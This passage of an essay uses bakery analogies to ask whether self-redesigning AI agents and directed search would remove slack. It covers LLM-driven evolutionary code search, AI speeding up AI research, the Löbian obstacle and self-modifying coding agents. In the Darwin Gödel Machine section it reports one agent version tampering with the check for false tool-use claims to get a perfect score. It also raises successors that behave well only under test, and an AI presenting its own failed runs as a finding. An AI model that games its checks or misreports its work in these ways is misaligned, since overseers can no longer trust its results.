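The most relevant process in Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of cultural evolution is *guided variation*, in which people learn a practice from others, improve it through their own experience or reasoning, and pass on the improved version. An apprentice who learns a bread recipe, finds that less yeast works better and teaches the new recipe has changed the trade without any bakery going out of business.

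*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* contrasts guided variation with *content bias*, in which people compare the practices around them and adopt the one they judge best. Content bias changes only how common each practice is, so it needs variety, as natural selection does. If all 500 bakeries use the same recipe, neither can improve it, but guided variation still can because the improvement comes from the learner.

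B and C's imitation of A belongs in the second term if we count agents, because B and C change while they survive. But if we count schedules, it looks like selection, because A's schedule has spread at the expense of the others. Either way, the change is equally fast and no agent has to fail.

In a simple model of guided variation, each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between current practice and what the learners are aiming for. If the fraction is a tenth, more than half the gap is gone after seven generations and 99% after 44. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the population or how much advantage the improvement brings. Guided variation therefore removes two protections that slack has under natural selection, where slight disadvantages are hard to eliminate in small populations.

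However, the learners' aim now determines the result, and they may be wrong about which recipe achieves it.

### Language models as a source of variation

Directed search needs fewer trials than blind search if the designer's proposals succeed more often. Suppose one random change in 100,000 improves a program, while one in 20 of a good programmer's changes does. The programmer then needs 5,000 times fewer trials per improvement. But if each of the programmer's proposals costs 1,000 times as much as a random change, each improvement is only five times cheaper.

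Now that large language models can write code, researchers can test this by putting a model inside an evolutionary loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) lists FunSearch, published in 2024, among the pioneering systems that found new solutions better than human baselines. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator* program that scores candidates. The system then picks earlier programs from a database, gives them to language models to modify, and runs and scores the results. Only the best correct programs go back into the database. The system also maintains variety, for example by evolving separate populations on "islands".

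The loop keeps selection but replaces random mutation with edits by a language model that has learned from human code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of the evolving programs are themselves search methods. The language model uses a lot of compute to design a good search method, which ordinary computers then run many times with little compute.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system whose agents work more like engineers. Each island has a language-model agent that designs and runs experiments on a program before submitting the next version. The paper compares this system with an otherwise identical one whose agents could not experiment, using three language models on two heuristic-design tasks. The experimenting agents produced better programs and matched the final quality of the other systems with far fewer evaluations,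 though at a comparable cost. On twelve problems of finding the equation behind some data, they recovered more of the true equations than the version without experiments, other language-model systems and *genetic programming*, which varies programs by random mutation and recombination.

The last comparison comes closest to testing directed variation against blind variation, and directed variation did better, but it covers only one narrow kind of problem. Thinking before each trial saved trials more than it saved money, which is most useful when trials are slow. A bakery that must trade for a year to test each new layout, for example, would pay a lot to test three layouts instead of thirty.

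### How little the evolutionary part adds

If the language model's proposals are good, selection may add little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two much simpler methods, in which better programs do not leave more descendants. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

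| Task | Limit for each problem | Elaborate system | Independent samples did at least as well | Sampling in rounds did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Heuristics for optimization | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE specializes in machine-learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations and took about ten hours, while the simple methods took one to three hours.

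These results do not favor blind variation, because even the independent samples came from a model that had learned a lot of mathematics. Those samples lacked repeated selection, but on most of these tasks either they or the samples taken in rounds did about as well without it. In terms of the Price equation, nearly all the useful change came from the proposals.

The evidence is mixed. *CodeEvolve* reports tests that removed the system's components one at a time, and concludes that the system's success came from the combination, not from any single part. AlphaEvolve also did much better than the simple methods on one problem, finding that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, while the simple methods found 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints.

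Such hints can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve had to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached its best known result in three runs out of three with a prompt full of advice, and in one out of three with a bare prompt. Reformulating a problem helped even more. In one case, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to search a wider class of functions, every method they tested reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, a further gain about twenty times as large as the first.

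People supplied that reformulation. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might find the reformulation itself. The result still matters for self-redesign, because an agent that changes only the details of its design may soon run out of improvements, but it can improve much further if it can also reconsider what it is trying to improve.

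### When the thing being improved is an agent

An agent's abilities are harder to judge than a circle packing, which a computer can score instantly by checking whether the circles overlap and adding up their radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran a small version of this test with *scaffolds*, programs that organize a series of calls to a language model, for example by having it draft an answer and then check it. Three automated methods each tried 50 to 90 scaffolds on questions from a mathematics competition and kept the one that scored best.

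All three winners did worse on new questions than majority voting, a scaffold that needed no search. It asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the questions used to select them and the new ones, compared with about 5 points for majority voting.

Luck explains much of the difference. Each scaffold answered about 100 questions, counting repetitions, and the figures Gideoni and colleagues give for the majority vote imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a test of that size. If 50 equally good scaffolds are tested this way, the top score will typically be 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will look about 5 points better than it is. A search that tries more scaffolds without testing them more carefully will more often pick one that was only lucky.

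Retesting the top fifth of the scaffolds solved most of the problem in this case, and independent sampling then found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. But evaluating a scaffold once typically costs $1 to $10, and reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than twenty times the usual testing. Confirming a 0.01% improvement in a short program would take 180,000 runs, and that many runs with a scaffold could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

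A scaffold is also much simpler than a whole agent. Coding agents that rewrite their own programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have improved their scores on programming tests, but only with extensive testing. An agent that competes for decades also needs qualities that no quick test measures, such as being trustworthy to partners and surviving a bad year. Directed search loses much of its speed advantage for these qualities, because the designer has to wait for the same slow results that selection depends on.

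### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies redesign whole agents all the time, and they increasingly use their current models to do it. This counts as self-redesign if the term includes designing one's successors, although the companies choose the aims. It gives some idea of how much faster directed search becomes when the designers improve too, but not of how it compares with blind variation, since nobody tries to improve frontier models by random mutation.

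The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

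The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when one adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

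Anthropic's own statements also suggest that AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

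Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that larger training runs and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power grows only as it did before, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

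Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

If Cotra's model is roughly right, designers who think ten times as fast improve their products only about twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would face the same limit whenever it needed to run a test. Cotra's more alarming conclusion is that each improvement may speed up the next. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year.

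Google DeepMind's account has been less consistent. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. But in an interview the *Financial Times* published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve later AI. He called it a significant factor in the lab's stronger competitive position, according to Faridi (2026) in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

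Both statements can be true, because AI could do a lot of useful work on each model without making the lab's overall progress much faster than its earlier trend, especially if problems get harder at the same time. The statements also had different purposes, since a company has reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to emphasize it after a run of successful releases. Neither includes a figure comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

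### What a search can measure

Directed search removes the inefficiencies it can measure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. It recommends such systems for safety problems that can be framed as optimizing one or a few numbers. But results on measures held back from the search typically lagged behind results on the measures it was optimizing, and people had to find out why before running it again.

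A bakery that searched for savings in this way would quickly find the oven that burns all night, because the gas meter records it. It would also find the cost of the rose garden. Suppose the garden reduces growth by 1% but adds 1.5% by keeping experienced staff, and nobody has noticed that it helps keep them. The search would lead bakeries to pave over their gardens, and those that did would grow 0.5% more slowly than those that didn't. Selection would favor bakeries with gardens, but at that rate they would take about 1,800 years to go from 1% of bakeries to 99%.

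Some slack that doesn't help an agent compete would also escape the search. Hours of leisure are easy to count, so an agent bent on winning can easily cut them. A baker's pleasure in a well-made loaf takes no separate time. If it makes the baker less competitive, that effect is mixed up with everything else the baker does, and finding it would require comparing bakers with and without the pleasure on all the work that matters. Agents are therefore likely to give up holidays, concerts and gardens before enjoyment that is part of the work itself.

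Agents that could inspect their own minds might learn to measure how much each feeling hinders them in competition, which would leave this kind of enjoyment less protected. But getting better at design would not automatically give them better tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

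## What self-redesign costs and why it can fail

Speed is useful only if the changes are improvements, and most changes to a complicated system make it worse. Even medicine, which is mostly the repair of bodies that have broken down, did more harm than good until about 1900, according to a claim cited in *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). Since then, health authorities have recommended some drugs and diets, sometimes after large trials, that they later found harmful. Improving a healthy brain should be harder than repairing a sick one.

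### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Anyone who wants to improve on an evolved trait should first explain why, if the change is beneficial, we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer.

Some of the tradeoffs that shaped the human body have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce. A drug that gave people more mental energy by burning more calories might have been harmful in the Stone Age but useful now. A drug that replaces sleep is more doubtful, because sleep does other things besides saving energy, and nobody fully understands them. Plentiful food therefore doesn't show that we can safely sleep less.

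Another answer is that evolution had no way to reach a better design. In the human eye, nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have no such gap. Human eyes would probably have had to get worse before any rewiring improved them, and selection does not favor a change for benefits that appear many generations later. An engineer could plan the whole change in advance.

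The last answer is that people want something different from what selection favors. Contraception lowers fitness, so we wouldn't expect evolution to provide it, but many people are glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone who makes this kind of change to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rain.

An agent that redesigns itself to win can't give this last answer, because it wants roughly what selection rewards. It has to rely on changed circumstances or on tools that evolution lacked, whereas an agent that redesigns itself to enjoy its roses more can use all three answers. So the challenge is a bigger obstacle to the changes the pessimists fear than to many of the changes people would want.

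This obstacle does not stay big for long, though. Almost everything would be different for an emulation, which does not eat or give birth and might do one narrow job for its whole existence. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* and say that more advanced technology will make it more reasonable to expect to outdo evolution at what it selects for. For AI systems that never evolved, the corresponding question is why training did not already produce the change.

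### When the parts depend on one another

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the *NK model* in the late 1980s to study designs whose parts affect each other, as they do in the eye. A design has *N* parts, each in one of two states. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. The model draws these contributions at random, and the design's fitness is their average.

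If *K* is zero, a designer can improve the parts one at a time, in any order, and always arrive at the best design. If *K* is larger, each change also alters what other parts are worth. Suppose a bakery can use slow or quick dough and a cool or hot oven, and sells this many loaves a day:

| | Cool oven | Hot oven |
|---|---|---|
| Slow dough | 100 | 95 |
| Quick dough | 90 | 110 |

A bakery with slow dough and a cool oven is on a *local peak* because it would lose sales if it changed only the dough or only the oven, but would sell ten more loaves a day if it changed both.

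When every part depends on every other, the average number of local peaks is 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1). With 20 parts, there are about a million possible designs and about 50,000 local peaks. Each improvement also roughly halves the number of single changes that would improve the design further. From an average design, about ten of the 20 possible changes help at first, then about five, then two or three, so the search usually stalls after a handful of steps. Changing two parts at once gets past some of the peaks, but 20 parts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

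Completely random contributions are an extreme case. A baker who understands why quick dough needs a hot oven will change both together. Engineers often build from modules partly to keep *K* low, so the networks of standardized modules that Bostrom imagines would be comparatively easy to optimize. Nobody built the human brain to be easy to modify, which gives some support to Hanson's view that its parts are usually worth repurposing instead of discarding.

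However, a local peak protects any trait on it. Cruelty or envy could be as hard to remove as music. A designer who knew enough to plan several changes at once might remove any of them.

### What it costs to confirm a small gain

Suppose a designer has thought of a change that might raise output by 0.1%, but output varies by 10% from one trial to the next. A common rule of thumb gives the number of trials needed for each version:

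*n* ≈ 16(*σ*/*δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the trials and *δ* is the gain. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*), so with this many trials the gain is about 2.8 standard errors. A designer who accepts any change that appears to help by at least two standard errors will accept a real gain of this size about 80% of the time and a useless change about 2.5% of the time.

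In this case *σ*/*δ* is 100, so each version needs about 160,000 trials. If each trial takes a day's work, one agent would need 877 years to test both versions. The improvement would then save it about a third of a day per year, so a sensible agent would not run the test.

The pessimist replies that a billion copies can share the work of testing. About one copy in 3,000 would have to take part, and they could finish in a day. A 0.1% gain for a billion copies adds the equivalent of a million days of work every day. Even if the copies in the test produced nothing useful, the gain would make up for their lost work in about eight hours.

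This reply is strong if the copies do similar work. But suppose the billion workers were spread evenly over the million kinds of worker that Hanson's economy might contain, and the designer could learn nothing about one kind from testing another. Then only a thousand copies could share each test, and they would take 320 days to complete it. The gain would be worth one day of work per day across all thousand copies, so they would need another 877 years to make up for the work spent on the test.

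### When to stop optimizing

An agent that wants to win should keep testing until the expected gain from the next test equals its cost. Suppose *M* copies each produce one unit of output a day and will use the design for *T* days. If a fraction *q* of tests uncover a real gain of size *δ*, the average test is worth *qMTδ*. It needs 32(*σ*/*δ*)² trials for the two versions together, at a cost of *c* each. Setting the two equal gives the smallest gain worth looking for:

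*δ*³ = 32*cσ*² / (*qMT*)

Suppose output varies by 10%, each trial uses up a full day's output, and a design stays in use for 1,000 days. Suppose also that one proposal in 20 would help and the test detects 80% of those, so *q* is 4%.

| Copies | Smallest gain worth testing for | Trials for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 800 |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 80,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.02% | 8 million |

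Having a thousand times as many copies lowers the threshold only tenfold. On these assumptions, a chain would need 8,000 bakeries to justify an experiment testing whether gardens reduce output by 1%. An expense that shows up on a bill can be found without an experiment, so the chain would get rid of the all-night oven much sooner.

The amount of idle slack left depends on how many inefficiencies fall below the threshold for testing. With a billion copies, a feature that reduces output by 0.01% is not worth testing. One such feature hardly matters, but a thousand would together reduce output by nearly 10%. Ordinary selection would also be very slow to remove them.

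The pessimist could reply that the agent should test all thousand features together, switching each one on or off at random in every trial. Every trial would then provide evidence about every feature. Testing would take about a thousandth of the resources per feature, and the threshold would fall tenfold to 0.002%. This works best if the features' effects add up. If they depend on one another, as in the NK model, a feature's average effect over random combinations may be a poor guide to its effect in the design the agent uses.

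Rapid progress would raise the smallest gain worth testing for. If a design became obsolete after ten days instead of a thousand, that threshold would be almost five times as high. Small inefficiencies are therefore more likely to survive while designs are changing quickly. An agent would have more reason to remove them once progress slowed, though it would remove obvious ones at either speed.

The rule also assumes that the agent can survive a failed redesign. An agent that might not survive one should stop earlier or keep something in reserve.

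### Lucky results and misleading measures

Even an agent that followed this rule would make mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 proposed changes would help and the other 950 would do nothing, the test would pass about 40 of the useful ones and 24 of the useless ones, so more than a third of the changes the agent adopted would bring no benefit. If one of those 24 removed a love of music, the agent would have lost it without gaining anything. It might not look for the mistake, because it would not miss the music.

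Retesting the winners reduces this problem, but it does not help when the measure itself is wrong. A chain that judged its bakeries by how little bread they threw away might find that the top scorers baked too little and sold out by noon, and those bakeries would score well on every retest. The harder an agent searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find designs that score well without serving the aim, because its search covers more of the ways the measure and the aim can differ.

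### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent might try to prove that a change is good instead of testing it. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for agents of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). For example, a baker who acts only after proving the action safe might want to hand the bakery to a successor who follows the same rule. The baker can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, because some will concern situations nobody has foreseen. The baker therefore has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason from the same axioms, this means proving that the baker's own proofs are always right.

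A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write ⊢ for "the system proves" and □*P* for "the system has a proof of *P*". Then

if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*

In words, the system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. A baker who could prove this if-then claim for every statement could prove it for "rat poison is safe to eat", and so could prove that rat poison is safe to eat. A baker whose reasoning is sound therefore can't prove the claim for every statement.

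The baker can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. But that successor can approve only one whose axioms are weaker still, and after enough generations the axioms may be too weak to run a bakery with. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some partial ways around the obstacle.

Agents that settle for strong evidence instead of proof avoid this obstacle but accept some risk of error, which adds up over many redesigns. Strong evidence also requires extensive testing. To be 95% confident that a successor misbehaves in fewer than one situation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the situations the successor will face. A successor that recognized the tests might behave well only during them.

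### Agents that rewrite their own code

Working systems do not rely on proof that a change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system uses scores on programming tests where Schmidhuber's design would use a proof, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes.

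The system starts with one simple agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the result. Only the code around the language model changes.

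After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improved agents could edit files more precisely, and could make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. The gains were substantial, but the first agent was deliberately basic, and the final one only roughly matched the best verified open-source agent designed by people on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and considerable spending on language models.

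Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the redesigning never improved, scores rose at first and then leveled off. When the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The archive probably helped for the reason the NK model suggests. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have thrown them away. Some changes damaged an agent so badly that it could no longer edit code, and the system had to discard those versions. An agent that made such a change to its only copy could not undo it.

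The Polyglot run also shows how luck can inflate results. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so most of the difference could come from selecting an agent that got lucky. The agent may also have become too specialized in those tasks.

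Much of the improvement was real, however. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, though it hadn't been developed on that benchmark. The agent developed on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Using the SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised that model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

In other cases, agents improved more on the measure than on what it was meant to measure. A version developed only on Python tasks was slightly better at Python than one developed on all the languages, but worse at the others. Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and one version got a perfect score by interfering with the detection of false claims. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety, self-modification could make an agent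 worse in those respects with each generation.

Later systems try to choose and diagnose agents better. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. This is closer to what matters for a lineage, but it takes longer to measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which instead modifies its own tools while working on a task.

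In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that produces improvements, including the part that decides what an agent should work on next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote that part, and it stays the same. That can be good enough for programming, because an agent that programs better is usually better at modifying programs, including itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not work as well for poetry, because a better poet is not necessarily better at redesigning poets. Their agents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and did better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Versions that lacked either self-improvement or the archive of earlier agents made little or no progress. Some of what the agents learned about improving themselves also helped in a new field, grading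 mathematics. But the tests stayed fixed, and the results do not show that improvement would keep accelerating.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. They raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around it. With the same code, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%.

Their main idea is to compare failures before changing anything. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent, one of which is faulty. A designer who sees only this failure has a one in ten chance of guessing which part is faulty. If another task fails because of the same fault and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. The comparison uses records the system already has, so it requires no extra tests.

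Liu and colleagues support this with a proof and simulations in which each part is either right or wrong, regardless of the other parts. This is the easy case in the NK model, where *K* is zero and there are no local peaks. A designer in their simulation can still damage a working part, but fixing one part never makes another wrong. The Polyglot result suggests that the code around a language model is orderly enough for this approach. It is much weaker evidence about a brain or the inside of the language model. None of these experiments changed the inside of the model or tried to change any agent's motives.

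### Judging one's own work

All these systems used programming tests to determine which version was better. Often there is no such test, and an agent has to use its own judgment. The research group Epoch AI has studied how well AI models use their own judgment on the group's everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in its first round met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An agent that made the same mistake while testing changes to itself could reject a good design because of a fault in the test.

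*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round of evaluation in November 2026, none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This fits with another Epoch AI report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which concludes from early evidence that it cannot. AI can still speed up research a good deal while people choose the questions and check the answers.

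More capable models may not be better at judging their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that in Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

Such a bias could preserve far more slack than the effort of testing does. If an agent overrates its own work by 5%, it will reject any outside design that is less than 5% better, even if a billion copies share the effort of testing it. The surviving slack might not include anything worth having, because the agent would be protecting its habits rather than its values.

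Competition would correct some of these errors. A baker who wrongly prefers their own recipe will notice when customers go elsewhere, and a rival can use sales figures instead of its own opinion. But sales figures don't show whether an agent's successor still cares about roses, so the agent may have to rely on a judge that shares its blind spots.

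## When spare capacity is itself a competitive advantage

Even an agent that judged itself perfectly, and so kept no slack by mistake, would keep some on purpose to protect against disruptions. A bakery with no spare flour, for example, is efficient only until a delivery fails to arrive. If competition rewards reserves, even agents bent on winning would not eliminate everything that doesn't contribute to their current work. How reassuring this is depends on how large the reserves need to be and what they consist of.

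### An eye that pays only when it is complete

In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which must evolve in order and do nothing until all three are present. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food. An animal with a whole eye would beat every rival, but if the fittest always win, an animal with one part loses to its blind neighbors and the eye never evolves. (On Earth, partial eyes were probably useful at every stage.)

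Weaker selection can get the animals past this obstacle. In a herd of 50, a standard formula from population genetics gives a new mutation for the first part about a 1.2% chance of spreading to the whole herd, compared with 2% if the part did no harm. In a herd of 500, the chance is about one in a million. The larger herd produces ten times as many mutants, but that makes up for very little of the difference. However, the second part may sometimes arise before the first dies out.

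Too little selection also fails, because eyes would have no way to spread. Alexander tentatively suggests that Japanese carmakers had the right mixture after the Second World War. In his account, high tariffs at home protected them from American companies while they worked out better methods, and low American tariffs then let their better cars win.

One commenter thought the essay had identified the wrong obstacle. A real organism can change in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step, so a population changing without guidance would almost never evolve an eye, however much slack it had. If there were 100,000 possible changes at each step, the chance of making three particular ones in order would be one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The commenter argued that protected companies and well-funded laboratories face the same problem, and that most will fail unless somebody chooses promising projects.

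Agents that redesign themselves might be able to choose which slack to keep. A designer who can picture the finished eye knows which parts to build and needs only enough food to carry two temporarily useless ones. Alexander describes an inventor who could develop fusion power in ten years with $10 million but has to sell lemonade to eat. Investors can fund the work now in return for a share of later profits. An agent with foresight and credit could therefore budget for its unprofitable stages and cut everything else, including the accidental slack that also protects things like rose gardens.

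### Who can afford a reserve

Competition may eliminate a reserve before it is needed, even if it would help in the long run. Alexander imagines another planet, where a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shielded animals need 1% more food. At that disadvantage, they fall from 99% of the population to 1% in 924 generations, so if flares come 10,000 generations apart, almost the only shielded animals alive when one comes are new mutants.

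Foresight helps with this only if the agent can also keep what it has. An agent that expected the flare and kept its shield would fall behind its rivals for 10,000 generations. It would then inherit the planet, but only if its rivals couldn't take its land before the flare. Alexander finds the same pattern in the strategy game *Civilization*. A player on an isolated continent can accept being 10% weaker next turn to be twice as strong ten turns later, but a player with an armed neighbor usually can't.

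His remedy is for groups to compete with one another while each group's rules limit competition among its members. For example, a university that reviewed its researchers every year would favor someone with five minor papers over someone halfway through the first of three steps toward a breakthrough. Tenure protects the second researcher. If it also leads to better research, universities that offer it should attract more money, and others should copy them. Shulman's superorganisms, groups of copies with shared aims, could easily impose such rules and might keep reserves that no lone competitor could maintain.

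But competition between groups rewards a result even when groups reach it by unpleasant means. Alexander cites an experiment in which researchers bred groups of insects for small populations, and the insects began eating one another's young. A commenter who checked the original 1976 study of beetles found that some groups instead developed more slowly or became less fertile.

### Average growth and long-run growth

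Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A risky type of plant multiplies by 2 in good years and by 0.4 in bad ones. A steady type multiplies by 1.2 in good years and by 1.0 in bad ones. The risky type has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.1. But growth compounds, so what matters over many years is the geometric mean:

risky: √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89  steady: √(1.2 × 1.0) ≈ 1.10

After 50 good years and 50 bad ones, a population of a million risky plants has shrunk to about 14, while the steady type has grown about 9,100-fold. The risky type's average is high only because a few very lucky populations become enormous. Biologists call it *bet-hedging* when an organism accepts a lower average in exchange for steadier results.

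An agent can work out how much to hold back. Suppose that each period brings a catastrophe with probability *p*, which kills everything except a dormant reserve. Let *φ* be the fraction in reserve, and ignore the little that the reserve adds in good periods. The long-run growth rate is then

(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *φ*) + *p* ln *φ* + a constant

This is highest when *φ* = *p*. *Integrative biology of persister cell formation* (Berkvens, Chauhan and Bruggeman, 2022) gives the same rule for bacteria, that the best reserve equals the chance of a catastrophe. The table shows how much worse other reserves do when that chance is 1%.

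| Fraction in reserve | Growth lost per period, compared with the best reserve |
|---|---|
| None | Everything, at the first catastrophe |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 6.9% |

Having no reserve is fatal, but a reserve ten times too large slows growth more than one ten times too small. An agent can still calculate the right reserve under ordinary uncertainty about the odds. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it should keep the average, 1%, in reserve.

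The agent still has to decide how far ahead to look. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and found that those with the same geometric mean fitness could have different chances of surviving for 100 generations. In another simulation, parents divided their offspring between a rich but dangerous habitat and a poor but steady one. Sending about 85% to the dangerous habitat gave the highest geometric mean, but the best split for survival depended on the number of generations. Two perfect optimizers with different time horizons might therefore keep different reserves.

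### What seeds and bacteria hold back

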